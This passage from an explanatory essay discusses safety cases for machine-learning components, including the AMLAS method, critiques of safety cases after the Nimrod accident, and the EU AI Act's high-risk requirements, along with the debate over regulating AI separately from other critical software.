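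Setting the case out like this helps a reviewer see what to question. A reviewer could ask whether the 3,000 vehicles were independent or the same 200 commuters passing fifteen times, and whether the loop failed to count any bicycles. The case also doesn't cover snow, for which the city would need a different claim, perhaps that the controller adds a fixed delay whenever it snows.

Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York turned this into a method for learned components in 2021, called AMLAS. It has six stages, and each produces a piece of the argument:

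1. Define the component's role in the system and the hazards it could contribute to.
2. Turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the component, such as a maximum miss rate for motorcycles.
3. Justify the data.
4. Justify the choice of model and the training.
5. Verify the trained model on data its developers haven't seen.
6. Show that it still meets its requirements once installed.

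The second stage is the most valuable because it requires someone to connect a miss rate with a collision. Teams that start from the data tend to skip this stage.

Lee and colleagues think that safety cases from aviation and nuclear engineering can't be applied unchanged to language models and agents. Developers discover what such a model can do only after training it. There may be no right answers to test against, so the argument is often that the system is no worse than what people used before. The supplier may also update the model without telling the company that wrote the safety case, leaving the case out of date. Lee and colleagues offer a template that breaks the main claim into smaller ones and links them to seven families of evidence, from field data to formal proof. It also includes patterns for problems such as a model that keeps changing. They tried it on a government system for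 evaluating tenders, but not on one where lives are at stake.

Nancy Leveson, who ran the 27-program experiment with John Knight, objected in 2011 that engineers who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. She preferred hazard analysis, which starts by looking for ways in which the system could cause harm.

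In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for some thirty years, and that the work had become a paperwork exercise. A good safety case would have revealed the fire risk.

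Supporters reply that developers should question their own arguments as part of the job. In Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, developers search for reasons why an argument might fail and record how they dealt with each one. This probably helps, but the developers still choose which doubts to write down. An outside reviewer with no stake in the launch date seems a better safeguard, and aviation and UL 4600 both require some independence.

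### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic, so the crossroads camera almost certainly qualifies. Its supplier would have to manage risks throughout the camera's life, train it on relevant and sufficiently representative data, keep technical documents and automatic logs, and tell the city about the camera's limits. The city's staff would have to be able to override the camera, and the supplier would have to design it to account for their tendency to over-trust machines. The camera would also have to be accurate, robust and secure to an "appropriate" level.

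The Act doesn't give a number for that level. The supplier has to declare the camera's accuracy in the instructions, but 90 per cent might count as appropriate if nobody objects. For traffic systems, the supplier also carries out the conformity assessment without an outside body. A regulator could demand stronger evidence, but might struggle to get it. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) points out that formal proofs need access to a network's internals, which suppliers of commercial models rarely give, and proposes statistical certification for risk regulation.

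The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for systems like the camera, and a year later for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards meant to spell out what the duties require in practice weren't ready.

The Act leaves aircraft and cars to their own regulators, who must take its requirements into account when they write new rules. EASA's November 2025 proposal adapts the Act's high-risk duties to aviation, and EASA hopes to use the same framework for other parts of aviation later.

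### Rules for AI or rules for all critical software?

François Terrier, a French researcher on critical systems, argues in *No Trust without regulation!* (2023) that AI needs its own rules. He writes that nobody can certify any level of safety without suitable standards, and that vague specifications and opaque components defeat most of the traditional methods. David Parnas prefers stricter rules for all important software, which he called "long overdue" in his 2025 keynote. He argued that it will be very difficult to regulate AI as such, and proposed properties that regulators should require of every critical computer system, whatever its makers call it.

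Pete Warden, a software engineer, bases a similar view on the deaths that flaws in ordinary software have already caused. *Why the software industry needs a lot of regulation* (Warden, 2026) argues that it makes no difference to the victims whether a hostile AI or careless engineers caused a disaster. A general rule would also close a loophole in the definition of AI, under which a doctor's hand-written table of treatments is exempt from requirements that apply to an identical table produced by an expert system.

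Parnas's earlier work gives a good idea of what he would demand. Parnas (2011) wrote in slides that certification "begins with a well-documented, good design", and he expected certifiers who examine only the finished product to fail. He thought they should be independent of the design team but involved before the end. He would presumably also demand the documented limits, warnings to users and demonstrably correct behaviour that he called for in 2017.

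In aviation, an initiative sponsored by the FAA reduced approval to three "overarching properties", which Tan lists as intent, correctness and innocuity. Roughly, the developers must have specified the right behaviour, the product must behave that way, and anything extra in it must do no unacceptable harm. The first two are validation and verification. None of the three mentions code or neural networks, so in principle they apply to both. In practice, a certifier still needs AI-specific guidance to decide what evidence of correctness to accept for a network with a million parameters. The report that set out the three properties is not official guidance.

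The disagreement is partly about whether the technical detail belongs in the law or at a level below it. It becomes substantive when a learned component can't have the property at all. The FAA's first network would probably pass even Parnas's test for heuristics, because many altitudes are acceptable and a poor suggestion mostly wastes fuel. The eye-disease device would fail, because a patient either has the disease or doesn't, and the device's makers can't say in advance which patients it will miss. A regulator who applied Parnas's standard strictly would have to refuse the device, along with most of the FDA's list, and would then be accountable for the patients whose disease nobody found.
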